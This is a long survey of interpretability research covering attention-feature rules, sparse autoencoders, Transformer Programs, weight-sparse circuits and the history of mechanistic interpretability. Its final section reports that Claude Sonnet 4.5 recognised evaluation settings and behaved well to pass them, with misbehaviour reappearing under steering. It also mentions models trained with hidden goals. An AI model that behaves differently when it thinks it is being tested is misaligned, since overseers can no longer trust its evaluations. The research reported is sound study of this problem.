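Someone who looked only at the passages that most activate this feature would find ordinary web addresses. They would probably name it "end of a web address" and miss the exception, because none of those passages would contain "twitter".

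### How well the rules predict

With 24,576 incoming features there are about 604 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues consider only 10,000 for each outgoing feature. They take the 100 incoming features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 with the highest attention scores. They rank these pairs either by multiplying the two scores, as above, or by estimating from a small set of passages how much each pair affects the outgoing feature. The resulting description of a feature is a set of skip-gram rules joined by "or". It predicts "active" if any rule matches, so the order of the rules does not matter.

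The researchers tested 100 randomly chosen outgoing features from every head. For each feature, half the test passages were the ones that activated it most strongly, and half were random passages in which it was inactive. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Compared with multiplying the scores, estimating importance from passages found more of the active cases with fewer rules but produced more false positives. In later layers, the descriptions needed more rules and were still less accurate.

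The choice of passages makes the rules look better than they are. A random passage seldom resembles one that activates the feature, so testing on random passages rarely reveals that a rule is too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem matters most for absence rules, because a random sample will contain few web addresses with "twitter" in them, and a plain skip-gram rule gets those cases wrong.

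The paper gives different figures for how common absence rules are. The abstract reports them for over a quarter of first-layer features, and the introduction for over a third. The results section reports them for a majority of features, apparently across all layers, which fits its finding that they become more common in later layers. All three statements are consistent with absence rules for more than a quarter of features in the first layer and a majority overall.

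Even that is a rough estimate. The researchers checked only the highest-scoring pair for each outgoing feature, so they may have missed exceptions to other pairs. But they counted an incoming feature as an exception whenever it attracted more attention and had a value score even slightly below zero, however rarely the feature occurred. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature.

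An experiment on the first layer confirmed the suppression. The researchers added one to four copies of the suppressing word to the beginning of passages that matched a skip-gram rule, and the average activation fell further with each copy. The evidence for counting rules is weaker and consists of a few examples, such as a feature that responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

### The return of too many rules

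Rule extraction stalled in the 1990s partly because larger networks produced more rules than anyone could read, and the same problem arises with language models. If every outgoing feature needed about 100 rules, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with 2,048 such features each, would need about 29 million rules, compared with Saito and Nakano's 400 for one output. Those rules would still leave out the neurons and the ways that heads work together.

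Individual rules are at least easier to understand. Towell and Shavlik could name hidden units only because they had built their network from a textbook, whereas a sparse autoencoder provides candidate concepts for an ordinary network. A condition such as "Canadian city" can replace a separate rule for every city. This helps less when a feature covers a broad subject. A feature that responds to cars needs rules for "vehicle … sober", "vehicles … cruise", "truck … seat" and many others, though each can be read on its own.

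In the first layer, every incoming feature corresponds to a token, so the rules' conditions are words. In later layers, the conditions are internal features that need rules of their own, and the neurons in between have changed these features in ways the rules do not describe. The descriptions therefore get longer and less exact.

The method also assumes that the same incoming features determine both where a head attends and what it passes on. This assumption fails, for example, for a feature that fires when the previous word is an adjective, because the head attends to that word based on its position but passes on information about its meaning. Friedman and colleagues suggest training the autoencoders to favor short rules, much as the Bayesian method for stroke prediction favored short rule lists.

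### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, kept the explanations short by writing one program per attention head. They recorded where each head attended in a collection of simple stories, gave a summary of the pattern to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for Python code that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

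They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention. If a head divides its attention 70% to 30% between two words and the program predicts 50% each, the smaller figures for each word (0.5 and 0.3) add up to 0.8 and the larger ones (0.7 and 0.5) to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head averaged 69% overlap for GPT-2 small and 79% for Llama-3B, a much larger model.

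Replacing a head with a program is a stricter test than comparing their attention patterns. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with those that the programs fitted best, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose by as little as 16% on average. The programs determine only where a head attends, while the original weights still determine what it copies.

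This is less impressive than it sounds, because the heads easiest to imitate often contribute little. In TinyLlama, one of the four models, switching off the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than switching heads off at every level, so they captured something useful.

The program written for a head was also rarely the one that matched it best. In GPT-2, a program written for another head was a better match for 95.8% of heads. Many of the successful programs attend mainly to the first token of the text. This behavior is common among attention heads, so these programs do little to explain the function of any particular head.

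### Are the internal features real?

The rules, and most attribution graphs, depend on the directions learned by an autoencoder or transcoder. Nobody knows the true internal features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of its variation, because they had found the most common directions.

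The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each one random. In one version, every direction had to stay within about 37° of a random starting point. These autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
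| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the fully trained autoencoders found anything real, though it does not prove that they found nothing. The Texas and California experiment is better evidence for the features involved, since swapping them changed the answer in the predicted way.

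Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures in a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. Two of them could give worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin recommends dropping both. When the autoencoders differed only slightly, several measures ranked a different one best each time training started from new random weights.

An internal feature may also fail to appear when it should. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that some features in TopK autoencoders look meaningful in their strongest examples but disappear when someone rephrases the text without changing its meaning. This mostly affects rare features, whose scores lie close to the cutoff. A rule that used such a feature as its condition would match one wording of a sentence and miss another.

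### How much of a model the graphs explain

The cutoff also causes errors in attribution graphs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one internal feature at a time to zero and found that this changed the set of features that passed the cutoff in the next layer's autoencoder in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard graph keeps that set fixed. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, a small research model, its typical error was 74% of the size of the true change. Recalculating which features passed the cutoff reduced the error to 12%.

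In a test on matching verbs with their subjects, the corrected version was worse at predicting how the model's output would change, even though it described the autoencoder more accurately. Li studied TopK autoencoders, whereas Anthropic's transcoders have a separate threshold for each feature, so the percentages may not apply to the graphs of Claude.

Those graphs also have measured gaps. In a smaller 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for testing, the transcoder's features accounted for 80% of the input to the important parts of an average graph. By a stricter measure, which counts only complete explanations, the figure was 61%. The rest came from the correction terms, which nobody can interpret. Without the corrections and the fixed attention, the substitute model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. After an intervention, the substitute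 and the original responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

Even a graph with no such errors would not be enough to calculate the model's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out this limit in the attribution graphs it builds from pieces of a model's weights. A person with the Titanic list can work out the prediction for a new passenger, but an attribution graph records only how strongly one part of the model influenced another on one prompt. Even for that prompt, the recorded influence can be misleading. If an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a slight change in that token's score barely affects the output, so the graph shows a weak link even though removing the token could change the answer.

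## Neural networks trained to be readable

Attribution graphs and extracted rules describe language models that nobody designed to be readable. Other researchers restrict a network's form before training it, as Rivest and Letham did by limiting their models to rule lists. In image recognition, prototype networks and concept bottlenecks make only one stage of a network readable. Two later projects restricted an entire transformer, one by forcing it to behave like a computer program and the other by removing most of its connections.

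### Transformers that convert into Python

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a small programming language whose commands correspond to the parts of a transformer. Other researchers then wrote a tool that turns RASP code into a transformer's weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen did the reverse, training a transformer on examples and then converting it into code.

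This does not work with an ordinary transformer, whose heads and neurons all add their results to the same list of numbers for each token, where the results mix. Friedman and colleagues imposed three restrictions:

- Each token carries a set of named variables, at first only the token itself and its position. Every part of the network reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one.
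- An attention head matches each value of one variable with exactly one value of another. It attends only to the nearest token with the matching value and copies one variable from it. Some heads count the matching tokens instead.
- Lookup tables replace the ordinary neurons. Each table reads two variables and returns one of a fixed set of values.

Training normally shifts each weight slightly, but a head's choice of which variable to read can't change gradually. The researchers therefore started each head with a mixture of the options and gradually sharpened it until one option dominated. After training, their software keeps the most probable option and writes each head as a Python function made of if-statements. The code computes the same thing as the final network, and a programmer can step through it with an ordinary debugger.

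One of the simplest programs completes sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is the number that followed the earlier "a". Its first head labels each token with the token before it, so the "1" is labeled "a" and each "2" is labeled "b". Its second head finds a token whose label matches the current letter and copies it, so at the final "a" it copies the "1". The program got every held-out example right. The previous token and induction heads in GPT-2 use the same two steps.

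The researchers also tried seven harder tasks on short sequences of symbols. The line counts below are for the best programs after some automatic tidying.

| Task | Tokens correct | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Sort the symbols | 99.8% | 635 |
| Reverse their order | 99.8% | 713 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 |
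| Count how many symbols are equally common | 98.4% | 423 |
| Rank the symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |

The sequences had at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Accuracy fell when the researchers used longer sequences with more kinds of symbols, and in the hardest case it was over 50 percentage points below that of an ordinary transformer. Training seems to be the main obstacle, since more accurate programs exist. Two-layer networks trained from random settings to reverse sequences of up to 16 symbols got about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained only the remaining parts, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs.

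Transformer Programs also did about as well as small ordinary transformers on some language tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in news reports. These tasks only require labeling existing text, which is much easier than writing new text.

### Code that is exact but hard to follow

The programs do not always work as a programmer would expect. In a program of about 300 lines for sorting digits, one head checks for a 1 when filling an early position and for a 4 when filling most of the later ones. If it finds the digit, that digit becomes a more likely answer. The program adds up many such weighted results, much as the pneumonia rules were combined to estimate a patient's risk. Friedman and colleagues concede that such a program is better understood as a collection of readable functions than as a single readable algorithm.

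Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs and scored them more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if every token was correct. The best program for ranking symbols got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of whole answers. For adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. Better-chosen training examples and a larger network later raised the share of fully correct sums to 76.3%.

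Some of the errors come from converting mixtures into definite choices. At one point in training, an addition network whose heads still used mixtures got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2% right.

Reading the code helped the researchers find the causes of mistakes. One counting program had a perfect score on a sample of test cases, but a verification tool found that it answered 6 when given seven copies of the digit 4. The code showed that the program had correctly counted seven but could not output "7", because no training example had required that answer. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five then gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs.

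The ranking programs were harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. For second place, most of its code gave 3 a slightly higher score than 4, 15.89 to 15.80. One function then correctly counted four 4s, and the weights attached to that count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45. This fully explains the error, but the program had over 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its general method for ranking.

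### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a less drastic restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They kept the usual parts of a transformer but removed most of the connections between them. After every training step, their procedure sets all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training goes on, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, which should reduce superposition.

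The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens. To isolate the circuit for a task, a pruning program learns an on-off switch for every neuron and for every channel, meaning a single number that a head or layer reads or writes. It fixes each switched-off part at its average activation. The aim is to keep as few parts as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

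The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only a task's circuit from a sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections, and works as follows:

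1. In the first layer, two neurons process the opening mark. One sends a positive signal for either kind of mark. The other sends a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal from there. If it is positive, the model closes with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

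A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model closes both. Among 20 tokens they average 0.1, so the model wrongly closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

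The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The main components of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which were in the circuit. The main components of the bracket circuit had 283, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out had over 1,200 more.

### What the restriction costs

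Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply complete blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros disrupt this. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle complete blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip's units. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but not close it.

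Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026. When Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

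OpenAI does not expect to build its most capable models this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a special model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are very clean.

### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary one on two tasks, though the result was less clear on a third. Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that no model should contain, one that outputs "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between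 "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to finish sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender, but this shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in such cases, so it was not relying on the shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of them wrong.

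Pruning can therefore assemble a working circuit from parts that the model uses differently. This does not discredit every circuit that Gao and colleagues described. They had separate evidence for the bracket circuit, which predicted new mistakes by the full model. Drori also set the removed parts to zero instead of their average values, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault, and not necessarily the sparse training.

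### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. They then restored the weight only where a function applied. A function passed if it applied to at most half of the text and restoring the weight there undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

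The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed. The last column counts only weights whose description passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
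| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, about 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so a reader still has to work out what the weight does in those cases.

### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Even if sparse models take too much compute to replace ordinary ones, they might still help explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They trained for accurate text prediction even when one model started the calculation and the other finished it.

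The researchers then changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the ordinary model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These were four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest building bridges for narrow but important subjects, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything a large model does.

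Further training may also make an ordinary model easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work by Draye and others, who retrained a finished language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original, and attribution graphs became simpler. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. If that holds widely, researchers may be able to trace some circuits without specially training the model, though it can still be hard to say what even a small set of neurons represents.

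### Are these models interpretable in the way a rule list is?

A doctor can read all seven lines of the stroke list and work out the prediction for any patient. Like the list, the code of a Transformer Program describes the calculation accurately because it performs that calculation, though few people could keep 2,000 lines and their weights in mind. The shortest programs are the most like a rule list, but they solve problems for which a programmer could easily write better code.

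A weight-sparse transformer is further from a rule list. Its nonzero weights describe the model completely, but people have read only selected circuits, which still need testing by intervention. It seems more accurate to call these models easier to investigate than interpretable. That is still useful, as the prediction about long lists showed, but it doesn't give a court or hospital the assurance it could get from reading an entire rule list.

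### A third approach

Andreas Madsen and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that researchers should look beyond both built-in readability and post hoc explanation. They criticise the first mainly because designers often make only part of a network readable. One kind of network, for example, answers a question by running a readable series of steps, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest", but each step is an opaque network that may not perform the operation it is named after. They also argue that most companies lack the expertise to build specialised readable models. They criticise post hoc methods because researchers keep proposing new ones and later discovering that they are unfaithful, and cannot know in advance which will prove faithful.

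The paper proposes three alternatives, all of which train an otherwise ordinary network with explanation in mind:

- Train the network so that a particular explanation method becomes faithful. For example, one program selects the important words and the network sees only those. The danger is that the selecting program may work out the answer itself and signal it through its choice of words.
- Train the network so that faithfulness is easy to measure. A common test deletes the supposedly important words and checks whether the prediction changes, but an ordinary network may react to the gaps themselves. A network trained on texts with missing words can take the test fairly, and a computer can then search for the explanation that scores best.
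- Train the network to explain itself in words. Madsen and colleagues consider this risky, because people reward explanations that sound right without knowing how the network reached its answer.

Advocates of built-in readability reply to the point about companies, as the paper reports, that what businesses find convenient today should not decide which models are safe to use, and that the law may eventually require readable ones. The complaint about partly readable networks does not apply to small trees and rule lists, and the paper accepts that simple models are sometimes the right choice. Rudin's results on tabular data make this exception important.

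Much of that complaint also doesn't apply to Transformer Programs, because their restrictions cover every layer. Their difficulties are length and accuracy, which the paper's first two alternatives avoid by explaining much less. In the examples it gives, those methods identify which words or pixels mattered to a prediction. Even if they identified these faithfully, they would not explain how the network calculated the prediction.

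## The research communities and their changing aims

Much of the difference between rule lists and circuits comes from their designers having different users in mind. Knowing which words in a document affected a prediction may be enough for someone who wants to contest it, but not for someone who wants to know what else the model could do.

### Who the explanations were for

Researchers who built rule lists wrote mainly for people who make decisions or are affected by them. Letham and colleagues kept their rule list for predicting stroke about as complex as a score that doctors already used, and Rudin argued on behalf of defendants who could not see how COMPAS had scored them. Bau gives the example of START, a decision tree that emergency crews use to sort casualties. It is simple enough to memorise and apply in seconds without a computer.

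The early circuits researchers had no such user. Olah and colleagues studied the inner workings of InceptionV1 to find out what it had learned, and their readers were mostly other researchers. Many who joined them later came from AI safety. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that these newcomers often had no background in language research or even in machine learning. They were drawn in by arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. Since 2021 a training programme called MATS has been one of their main routes into the field, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have given millions of dollars in grants.

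A doctor usually wants to know why a model rated a particular patient as high risk. A safety researcher is more likely to ask what a system might do in a situation nobody has tested, which can't be worked out from a list of reasons for one output.

The two audiences overlap. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand those systems' capacities and limitations, whatever kind of model they use. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), which is about large neural networks, introduces its vision with the example of a general practitioner using AI to help with a diagnosis.

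### How "mechanistic interpretability" got its meanings

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in the first essay of the Circuits series. At the time, machine learning research was largely about images. Saphra found that, among papers at a leading machine learning conference that year, over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any conference on language. Interpretability research on images mostly used heat maps called saliency maps, and tests such as randomising a network's weights had cast doubt on several of them. Olah has since confirmed more than once that he meant the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps.

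The contrast had nothing to do with rule lists. A rule list doesn't need to be reverse-engineered, so there was little risk of confusing research on rule lists with the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks.

Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they published the first explicit definition in 2021. It compared their work to that of a programmer who tries to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. This describes a goal but does not specify what evidence would show that someone had reached it, and people began to use the term more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use by 2024:

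| Meaning | What it covers | Work that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | The name circuit in GPT-2 |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Automata extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s |
| Narrow cultural | Anything by the community that grew up around the Circuits work | A sparse autoencoder study without interventions, if its authors belong to that community |
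| Broad cultural | All research on AI interpretability, especially for language models | LIME |

Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", would be only part of such an explanation. A complete explanation would also show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction. Mueller and colleagues favour defining a mechanism as a causal chain, and point out that sparse autoencoders on their own provide only correlations.

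The cultural meanings are harder to apply consistently. In a popular guide from 2022, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. But he did not count the paper he credited with the technique, which had used it to edit facts stored in a model. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wondered in 2024 whether the difference was mainly one of "the authors' social network". Meanwhile, methods related to saliency maps had become part of the mechanistic toolkit, so the term no longer marked even the distinction Olah had coined it for.

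The changing label also makes the field's size hard to measure. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They found "interpretable machine learning" in 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024, while a search for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning found 23 from 2024. The figure of 23 certainly understates activity, because much of the work appeared on blogs and forums that the database does not cover, and some researchers do similar work without using the term.

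### The charge of reinvention

The Circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021. By then, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the insides of language models for about five years. They had examined neurons, attention heads and the geometry of internal representations. They had held their own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018, and their field's main conference had given the subject its own track in 2020.

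The two groups had little contact. Until mid-2023, the newer group shared most of its results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help others build more dangerous systems. Many language researchers therefore did not know that the group existed. The newer group's popular guides often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

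The complaints started when the newer group began to publish at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackBoxNLP, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvented probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations.

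Probing also shows that the complaint is about more than credit. By 2019, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and had learned to compare every result with a suitable baseline. Korznikov and colleagues showed a similar need for baselines in 2026, when their partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. Researchers who knew the probing literature would have had good reason to distrust those tests from the start.

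Stephen Casper made a broader version of the charge in a series of blog posts, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Filan (2023) interviewed Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, about the series. Casper argued that work on superposition partly repeated older research on "disentanglement", which tries to make networks represent separate concepts separately. Casper also pointed out that turning a network into a readable algorithm is a form of program synthesis, which has its own long literature. In a forum comment, Casper, posting as scasper, accepted that describing an old idea in new terms can be productive, but said that the new vocabulary for superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity" and that the neglect of program synthesis had led to a lot of unproductive work on toy problems.

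Other critics on the forums go further. One accuses the community of using a new name to distance itself from explanation methods with known weaknesses, and then running into the same weaknesses. Olah did want to distinguish the work from saliency maps, but that is not evidence that he was trying to escape criticism. The claim that the community ran into the same weaknesses is stronger, as the comparison with probing shows.

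### What was new

The best defence of the field's originality comes from two philosophers, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They consider the field distinctive because it aims to explain how a trained system works as a whole, much as biologists study an organism, but they do not claim that its methods are unique. Researchers in the field break the system into parts, work out what each part does, and use several kinds of evidence to test and revise the account. Kästner and Crook argue that most other work on explainable AI picks a separate method for each practical question and never combines the answers.

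One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond to both images and text. This made it easy to explain the mistake and to predict similar ones.

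Kästner and Crook also argue that this kind of research can test its explanations severely. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the evidence and would probably have failed had it been false. They give the handmade curve detectors as an example, because neurons built from a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have behaved less like the trained ones. Their argument seems right for the basic algorithm, but not for the handling of colour and texture.

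The comparison is with methods such as LIME, so none of this really answers the language researchers. Interventions on neural networks also predate 2020. Mueller and colleagues trace them to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began changing activations and observing the effects. One team used a probe to decide how to alter a language model's activations, and another switched neurons on and off in image-generating networks. In 2020 Vig and colleagues scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on a language model's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit this study and another from the same year with first using activation patching on neural networks.

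Whether the work was new depends on the field it is compared with. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach "crucial and novel" in computer vision but see its goals and methods in language as a direct continuation of existing research. They still credit the newer group with a real advance in language, because earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together. This division of credit seems fair, and it is compatible with Kästner and Crook's argument because their main case, the curve circuit in InceptionV1, comes from computer vision.

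The communities have since moved closer together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash led both to re-examine and combine their methods. Language researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to incentives, since students need supervisors and funders need people to fund. Some differences remain, such as the language researchers' greater interest in linguistics and automata theory. But Saphra also co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which deliberately connects current methods to older work.

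### Competing histories

Histories of mechanistic interpretability differ on what counts as the field's past. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare the field's history to that of psychology, which once studied only behaviour and began to study mental processes in the 1960s. They liken saliency maps to the study of behaviour and mechanistic work to the study of mental processes. The table compares their account with four others.

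| History | Where it begins | How it reaches mechanistic interpretability | Rule lists and other readable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau | Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing, then two approaches from about 1985 | Psychologists' studies of trained networks, which became urgent after AlexNet | A parallel approach led by statisticians, still active |
| Mueller and colleagues | Backpropagation in 1986 | Rule extraction, visualisation, probes, then interventions | Only a remark that older models were generally more transparent |
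| Davies and Khakzar | Saliency maps and early studies of neurons | A shift from explaining outputs to studying representations and algorithms | A separate subject |
| Barez and colleagues | Minsky and Papert in 1969 | Hidden units, visualisation, probes, attention, then the Circuits work | No mention in the historical section |
| Sawant and Krejčí | Post hoc methods such as Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP | Probes, attention maps, then the problem of superposition | "Rule based" in the heading, but no discussion |

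Sawant and Krejčí suggest the most direct line of descent in a section headed "From Rule based Interpretable ML to Mechanistic Interpretability". The section does not support this connection, because it does not discuss any rule lists or decision trees. The omission may result from the review's selection criteria, which exclude classical machine learning models and concentrate on work since 2018. It is therefore weak evidence about whether rule lists had any influence. Later, the article describes rules as a form into which researchers hope to translate what networks have learned.

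Barez and colleagues are more careful, writing that "from today's perspective" much earlier research can count as part of the field's history, even though it came before the name. This is a reasonable way to group similar work, but similarity does not show influence. The automata of the 1990s would resemble modern circuits even if nobody who studied circuits had read about them. The survey has a stronger case for influence with sparse autoencoders, which build directly on decades of research into sparse coding, a way of describing data with a few elements from a large set.

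The evidence best fits Bau's account, in which research on rule lists and research on circuits developed side by side and neither grew out of the other in any strong sense. The Circuits work came out of efforts to visualise image networks and later drew on separate work analysing language models. CORELS and the optimal decision trees descend from the work of Rivest, Quinlan and Breiman.

The 1990s programs that extracted rules from neural networks connected the two fields by describing networks in the readable form of rule-based learning. Interest in automata survived mainly among language researchers, including Weiss, whose RASP language later inspired Transformer Programs. Researchers in both fields are also dissatisfied with post hoc explanations. Kästner and Crook quote Rudin's complaint that such methods do not give enough detail about what an opaque model is doing, but they propose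 investigating the model more thoroughly, whereas Rudin would replace it where possible.

### Complete understanding or useful results?

By 2025 mechanistic researchers disagreed about their aims. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, turn out well. It would judge its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for problems the team expects with future ones. One example is to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether other researchers can discover it without being told.

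The post's main example, which Nanda (2025) also used in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, a technique called steering, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

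The researchers had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better. The example is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. The accuracy of the 8% figure is less certain, because steering only partly removed the problem, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to tell behaviour a model was hiding from a side effect of the intervention.

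The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without learning what level of accuracy would be good enough. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers had expected classifiers built on a few readable internal features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The researchers still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

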